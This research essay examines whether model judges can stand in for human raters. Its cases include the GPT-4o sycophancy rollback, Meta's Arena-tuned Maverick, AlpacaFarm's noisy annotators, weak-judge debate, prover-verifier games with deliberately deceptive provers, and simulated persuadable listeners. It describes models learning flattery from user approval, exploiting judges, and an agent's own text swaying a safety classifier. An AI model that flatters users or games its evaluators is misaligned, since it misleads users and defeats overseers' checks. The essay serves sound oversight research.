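Longer inputs can still make a model judge less accurate. The Claude Code classifier normally sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. When Anthropic added those, the classifier did worse on the real dangerous actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the decision. The comparison changed length and content together, so their effects can't be separated.

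This also limits what we can conclude from the classifier's flat rate. Sessions grew longer, but the classifier read a shortened record of them. A judge that reads everything might get worse as a session goes on, but that would be because of the text in front of it, and a researcher could reverse the effect by removing some of that text.

A model judge's ratings could also drift if a researcher asked it to rate many items in one conversation, because its earlier verdicts would be part of the input. Brown and colleagues found that an earlier verdict can sway a model judge even when the evidence contradicts it. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the shrinking assessments in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, since a fresh copy of the judge given the same solutions would presumably have written much the same.

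A researcher can test a model judge for this kind of drift by placing identical items early and late in a long input, and can test people by repeating items across a shift. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend a related check, planting known errors to see whether human reviewers catch them.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that fatigue could affect training, though they don't measure this effect. A tired user approves a fluent explanation without checking it. If the developer treats this approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next user will be even less likely to check them. Developers do train models on users' approval, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a model after doing so.

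### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

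OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail about the training and the decision to launch.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

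This can happen even if no signal's score for any answer changes. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while on users' thumbs ratings they score 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer wins once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings make up more than a third of the total. OpenAI has not published the actual weighting it used, so nobody outside the company can say how close the earlier model was to such a threshold.

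Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

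The evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch did not test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over its staff's impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to offer some users an early trial version, and to favour long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback.

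### What the rollback can show about ratings

The case shows that users' immediate approval can favour a model that its developer considers harmful. This happened in a product with about 500 million weekly users, so the problem isn't confined to laboratory tasks. Similarly, in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers were equally satisfied with two chatbots until they learned what they had bought.

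We can't tell from this how much of the change came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that several changes may have contributed. It has not published results for a model trained with all the other changes but without those ratings, or the size of the advantage in the A/B test.

The users' approval is also hard to classify as an error. There is no gold label for how much encouragement an answer should contain, and some people may still have preferred the new version after thinking about it. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had measured how often users accepted false statements or regretted following the model's advice. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted false statements in a controlled experiment, on a much smaller scale.

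The staff who had doubts were people too, so the rollback doesn't show a simple contrast between human and model judgment. They spent longer with the model than a user who rates a single reply, and they knew OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour. Their experience suggests that the kind of output that passes a quick human rating can fail a longer human inspection.

The case provides even less evidence about model judges. OpenAI doesn't specify whether people, models or fixed rules scored the offline evaluations. Those evaluations missed sycophancy at least partly because none of the tests used to approve the launch measured it, and even a capable model judge can't report a problem that nobody asks it to assess. The main reward signal may have relied on human ratings, model ratings or both, so its apparent resistance to flattery isn't evidence that models resist flattery better than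 people do.

To test this case in the laboratory, researchers could train one model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and another on a model judge's ratings of the same conversations. If only the first model became sycophantic, that would suggest the judge doesn't share the users' weakness. But the second could easily become sycophantic too, since Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models often scored answers that agreed with the user above correct ones.

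### Votes on a public leaderboard

Votes on Arena, the public voting site, are another record of people approving what they like. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported that one of them, Maverick, had taken second place on the site. The Maverick on Arena was an experimental version that Meta had adapted for conversation, and it differed from the one developers could download.

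After complaints, Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Many of its answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences. The downloadable version ranked about 32nd when they added it to the site.

The two versions came from the same model family, so the difference in rank suggests that adapting a model to voters' tastes can greatly improve its position. It doesn't show that voters were misled, because Arena has no gold labels for most requests and a visitor who enjoys a lively answer to a casual question hasn't made a mistake. The votes become misleading when readers treat the ranking as a measure of knowledge or reasoning.

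More recent evidence suggests that a single preference is also rather unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose which of two answers they would rather receive, much as Arena's visitors do. Three days later, ten of them repeated some of their judgments without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

Suppose each person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability *q* each time. Two reports by the same person match if both are right or both are wrong, so the match rate is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A match rate of 68% implies that *q* is 0.8, so one vote in five goes against the voter's own preference. The calculation ignores ties and assumes that every comparison is equally hard. In practice, people were less consistent when they had called one answer only slightly better, and the researchers left those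 cases out of their later tests of models.

Averaging thousands of votes will cancel out such changes of mind, but not a widespread preference for enthusiastic answers. That preference matters most when a developer trains a model on the votes, as Wen and colleagues did with their general reward model.

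## Attempts to give model judges human limits

If one human vote in five goes against the voter's own preference, a model judge that always gives the same verdict imitates a human rater poorly, even when it is right on average. Researchers have tried to make model judges more like people by adding random mistakes, using weaker models and explicitly simulating a listener's beliefs. These methods reproduce some effects of human judgment, but there is little evidence that they reproduce the mistakes that lead people to accept a wrong answer.

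### Random mistakes in AlpacaFarm

In 2023, Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 with one fixed set of instructions agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth human rater did (66%). But training on GPT-4's ratings produced different results from training on human ones. When crowdworkers both supplied the ratings and judged the results, the trained model's answers scored higher as optimisation continued, and then lower. When GPT-4 did both, the scores only rose. A researcher who saw only the GPT-4 results would have concluded that developers could safely train for much longer.

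To reproduce the decline, Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The annotators differed in their instructions, number of worked examples and batch size. One GPT-4 annotator was told to favour long answers and another to favour short ones.

The researchers also made the annotators inconsistent by replacing half of their verdicts with coin tosses. A coin toss contradicts the original verdict half the time, so this reversed a quarter of all verdicts. It also halved the cost, because models had to rate only half the pairs. With these annotators, popularity rose and then fell, as it had with people.

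The noise caused most of this effect. When Dubois and colleagues tested the components separately, GPT-4 alone with added noise produced the decline, while the 13 annotators without noise did not. They chose to reverse 25% of verdicts because it was the lowest level of noise they tried that produced a decline, after 17.5% proved too low.

The match with human results is therefore partly a product of the simulation's design. The noisy pool was also less consistent than the crowdworkers it imitated. A single verdict differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time in the noisy pool, compared with 35% for crowdworkers and 26% for the pool without noise. If reproducing the human results takes more noise than people show, something besides noise may have contributed to the decline with human ratings.

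### Why random noise is not enough

Random mistakes can harm training when the reward model has limited data. Suppose a certain phrase makes answers worse, and raters choose the wrong answer 25% of the time. If the phrase appears in only five comparisons, there is about a 10% chance that most of the ratings will favour it. If it appears in 50, the chance is close to zero. A reward model trained on thousands of rare features will get some of them wrong by chance, and strong optimisation will find those features. Collecting more ratings corrects such errors.

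More ratings do not correct a mistake that most raters make. In the invented example below, two groups of raters each compare 1,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and each group makes 250 mistakes. In 200 of the pairs, the wrong answer cites an invented statistic. The last two columns give the advantage that a Bradley-Terry reward model would assign to the right answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct choices to mistakes.

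| Raters' mistakes | Mistakes on 800 ordinary pairs | Mistakes on 200 pairs with an invented statistic | Advantage of the right answer, ordinary pairs | Advantage of the right answer, invented statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 50 | +1.10 | +1.10 |
| Systematic | 100 | 150 | +1.95 | −1.10 |

Two groups of raters can both agree with the gold labels 75% of the time but make different kinds of errors. If the first group errs at random and the second errs because invented statistics persuade it, a model trained on the first group's ratings learns to avoid invented statistics, whereas a model trained on the second group's learns to produce them. Adding random errors to a careful judge's verdicts reproduces the first group's pattern, so it weakens the reward without creating an incentive to mislead.

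The decline in AlpacaFarm also differs from the failure that Wen and colleagues found. In AlpacaFarm, evaluators eventually liked the answers less because they did not share the reward model's accidental errors. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people approved of more answers although accuracy had barely changed. This can happen only if evaluators are prone to the same kind of mistake that the reward encouraged.

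The simulated annotators shared some systematic preferences with people. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. These preferences appeared without deliberate instructions, apart from the two opposing ones about length. A researcher could add another bias through instructions, but would first have to measure its size in people. Instructions can also make a bias too strong, as happened with the beliefs that Carro and colleagues gave their judges.

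The noisy pool's ratings were more realistic than GPT-4's, but training on them produced a worse model. People preferred its answers to Davinci003's 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on GPT-4's ratings and 55% for one trained on human ratings. The figure was 44% before any of this training. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the noisy pool for comparing training methods and a consistent judge for training a model that people will use.

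### Judges with less ability or less information

A weak model supervising a stronger one is in a similar position to a person supervising a system that knows more than they do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. The results were mixed on tasks without this gap in information.

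These results concern models only. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, also tested people and hid the source text from both human and model judges. Some of Wen and colleagues' human verdicts came from this study. People were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after reading a debate, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of persuasion and deception by language models. Model judges were right 75.6% of the time with debate, compared with 92.5% for a model that could read the text.

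The model judges' results correctly suggested that debate would help people, but their accuracy underestimated human accuracy by about 12 points. The human and model results come from separate parts of the study, so differences between the debates may explain some of this gap. Still, there is no reason to expect a weakened model to be exactly as weak as a person.

A judge that matches people's overall error rate may still make different errors. Suppose a model gives 100 different wrong answers, and that people and a weak judge would each accept 40 of them. If the two sets are unrelated, they will share about 16 answers. Training that rewards the judge's approval will favour the 40 answers the judge accepts, and people would accept about 16 of those. The judge's false positive rate would rise to 100%, while the human rate would stay at about 40%.

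Small models have weaknesses that people lack. In the EMBER test, Llama 3 8B rejected about half of the right answers that contained hedging, while people's accuracy hardly changed. Training a model against such a judge would teach it to sound certain, even if its human readers did not care.

Hiding the passage from a model judge is also different from giving a person too little time to read it. A person with three minutes can look up a real fragment quoted by Wen and colleagues' trained model, find it in the passage, and trust the wrong answer more. A judge without the passage can't look up the quote, so it can't be misled this way.

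A closer imitation might let the judge run two or three searches and read only the sentences it finds. The researcher would then have to check whether the judge accepts the same wrong answers as hurried people. The two-test reward in the programming task imitated human evaluators fairly well because Wen and colleagues had first studied which tests people wrote.

Lack of information is only one way people may fall behind the systems they supervise. Carro and colleagues expect future systems to exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge, and argue that experiments should ideally give debaters several such advantages over the judge.

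### Small verifiers and hurried people

The prover-verifier game is the best evidence that a weak model can be useful in place of people. Kirchner and colleagues chose a small verifier partly as a proxy for people, then tested with people whether training against it had worked.

The prover's reward depended on whether its solution was correct and on the verifier's score. For each problem, the prover wrote a batch of solutions in either a helpful or a deceptive role. Solutions that scored below the batch average received −1. A solution that scored 0.6 points above the average received +0.6 if it was correct in the helpful role or wrong in the deceptive role, and −0.6 otherwise. The prover therefore had to write convincing solutions in both roles.

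In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments. They had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of training. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four contractors who did no better than guessing.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from a model trained only for correctness as they did judging less optimised ones. The helpful prover trained in the paper's game achieved about half of the correctness-only model's gain in accuracy. By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those from before training.

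Training with the small verifier produced solutions that were easier for people to judge. This is a stronger result than agreement between a model and people on a fixed set of answers. The researchers said the transfer from verifier to people surprised them.

There is weaker evidence that small verifiers and people make the same mistakes. It comes from the flawed pilot study, in which ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. The contractors caught fewer deceptive solutions in later rounds. Boredom or tiredness might explain this, but practice can't, because it should have made them better at catching such solutions. The pilot also didn't compare the verifier's verdict on each solution with the contractors' verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the same flaws misled both.

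The pilot also included a prover whose only reward was the verifier's approval, which resembles ordinary RLHF. The verifier became somewhat harder to exploit over the rounds, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. The full game may therefore have helped people because it combined a small verifier, known correct answers and a deliberate attempt to mislead. A small model that only rates answers has not been shown to have the same effect.

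Even in the full game, a verifier can succeed for reasons unrelated to human judgment. By the end of the first round, the helpful and deceptive solutions differed so much in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. A verifier could have learned to recognise the style without checking the mathematics. By the last round, the classifier was close to guessing, so the verifier had to rely on something other than style.

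The problems were also school mathematics, which most adults could solve with enough time. Better-organised solutions help raters check more in 45 seconds, but they may help less when a rater lacks the knowledge to recognise a mistake.

### A simulated listener with explicit beliefs

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, from June 2026, presents PersuasionTrace, a system meant to model how a person's opinion changes. Its simulated listener assigns probabilities to a set of beliefs and updates them after each message, while a language model handles the conversation.

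For the claim "Social media are making people stupid", a language model generates four related beliefs, such as that short videos reduce attention span, and links them to the claim. Another model estimates how likely each combination of beliefs is. The researchers use these estimates to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each belief depends on the beliefs linked to it. Changing one belief can therefore change support for the main claim.

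When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments and rates how strongly each one supports the persuader's position, which beliefs it concerns, and how far it appeals to reason, emotion or credibility. Each simulated listener responds to one of these appeals. The system multiplies the odds of a belief by a factor that depends on the argument's support *p*, from 0 to 1, and its force *f*, which combines its relevance with the listener's susceptibility:

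factor = 1 + *f* × 2(*p* − 0.5), if *p* is above 0.5

With a force of 0.5 and support of 0.9, the factor is 1.4. A belief with a probability of 40% has odds of 0.67. Multiplying these by 1.4 gives odds of 0.93, so the probability rises to 48%. If the argument appeals only to reason and the listener responds only to emotion, the force is zero and the probability stays the same. The language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

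The researchers compared the Bayesian listener with two prompted language models, one of which also had a description of the belief network. For human likeness, the Bayesian listener scored 81 out of 100, conversations with real people scored 80, and the prompted models scored 65 and 64.

All of those scores came from another language model, GPT-5.4, which read each conversation along with the listener's reported opinions and rated how human the behaviour seemed. GPT-5.4 rated the Bayesian listener about as human as the real participants, but arguments that persuade the participants may still not persuade the listener. Using a model judge to validate a substitute for people leaves open the problem that the substitute was meant to solve.

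A second test used people's actual changes of opinion. The researchers gave each simulated listener a real participant's starting beliefs, then compared its final beliefs, and how they had changed, with those of people who had started in a similar position. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian listener, 0.145 for each of the prompted models, and 0.151 when one real person's result was used to predict another's, so the earlier large difference in human likeness had almost disappeared. This test covered only the claim about social media, with 76 people in the human comparison, and the researchers describe it as a pilot.

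Another problem with the prompted models was that, on average, simply repeating that the claim was true or false moved them more than GPT-5's arguments did. One prompted listener started with 3% support for government censorship of the internet. GPT-5's arguments for censorship hardly moved it, but repeated assertion raised its support to 92%. The Bayesian listener, by contrast, moved less in response to assertion than to GPT-5.

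The choice of listener can change how persuaders rank. When the repetitive persuader was tested alongside five recent models, it ranked first with one prompted listener, second with the other and last with the Bayesian one. The Bayesian listener's resistance to bare repetition seems more human, but no people took part in this comparison, so the ranking it produced may be wrong in other ways.

The researchers also assumed that some simulated listeners would respond only to emotion and others only to credibility. Among 32 real participants, appeals to the speaker's credibility were associated with less persuasion, and emotional appeals had no clear effect. In a separate analysis of 84 people, those who changed their minds more had received more emotional messages, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.043). An experiment with this simulator could show what would happen if people were susceptible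 to emotion, but it can't establish that they are.

PersuasionTrace mostly concerns opinions without a correct answer. Before using such a listener to study misleading answers, researchers would need to compare how often it and time-limited people accept false claims.

### Combining a few human verdicts with many model ratings

A researcher who doesn't trust a simulated person can keep some real ones and use model ratings to make the human data go further. One common method, prediction-powered inference, has the judge rate everything and uses a smaller sample with true scores to correct it:

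estimate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (true score − judge's score) on the small sample

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. It also accepts 72% of another 200 answers, but careful checkers find that only 60% of those 200 are correct. The judge's acceptance rate is 12 points too high on the small sample, so the estimate is that 58% of the 10,000 answers are correct.

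Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much this can save. For yes-or-no scores and random samples, even the best unbiased method can't make a set of true scores worth more than this many times its size:

maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. If the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the gain is at most twofold. A thousand gold labels combined with any number of model ratings are then equivalent to at most 2,000 gold labels alone.

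This limit applies even to accurate judges. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge recognises 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. ρ² is then only 0.39, so the maximum gain is 1.64. Because wrong answers are rare, about half of the answers the judge rejects are right.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on exam questions and on comparisons of chatbot answers. The gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Larger gains are possible when checking an answer is easier than producing it, or when the judge is much better than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as that model, the maximum gain rises to a factor of four. Sampling some kinds of question more heavily can also help, though in their tests it rarely raised the gain above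 two for the best models.

### When the judge lacks the human weakness

The formula for the maximum gain also applies when the score of interest is a hurried person's verdict instead of a gold label. It shows why a judge without a human weakness helps little in measuring that weakness.

The invented model described earlier gives 60 right and 40 wrong answers. People accept 90% of the right answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 40% to 70%. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones both times. The example also assumes that, within each group, people are equally likely to accept an answer whether or not the judge accepts it.

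| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval rate | 70% | 82% |
| Judge's approval rate | 58% | 58% |
| ρ² between human and judge verdicts | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Value of 1,000 human verdicts with unlimited judge ratings | about 1,220 | about 1,040 |

The judge's ratings add 22% to the value of the human sample before training and only 4% afterwards. As the model becomes better at misleading people, the ratings become less useful for predicting what people will accept. They add nothing on the wrong answers alone, so the human false positive rate has to be estimated entirely from human verdicts.

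A correction measured before training also becomes outdated. After training, it would still give a human approval rate of 70%, when the actual rate is 82%. The human sample therefore has to include outputs from the trained model, preferably from several stages of training.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 60% at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 95 wrong answers from each version of the model, with one independent verdict on each. Finding that many takes about 950 outputs if the model is right 90% of the time, and about 9,500 if it is right 99% of the time. A researcher needs more outputs to detect a smaller rise, or when counting only the questions that both versions get wrong.

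A strong model judge can reduce this work by finding answers that are probably wrong. Careful checkers confirm the gold labels, and hurried people then judge those answers, mixed with right ones so that they don't learn to reject everything. But if the judge selects all the answers, the sample will leave out wrong answers that also mislead the judge, and the researcher will miss the weaknesses that people and the judge share. The researcher can avoid this by adding a random selection of the answers that the judge accepted and weighting the results by how common each group is.

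Human raters must work under conditions that can produce the weakness being studied. Kirchner and colleagues limited each contractor in their main study to four hours in total to avoid the effects of practice and fatigue. That was sensible for studying readability, but a study of fatigue would need long shifts, with the answers in random order so that late items are no harder than early ones. A study of time pressure would need to give raters only the few minutes they have in ordinary work. With an hour and a search engine, their verdicts will be closer to the gold labels, and the weakness may disappear from the human sample too.
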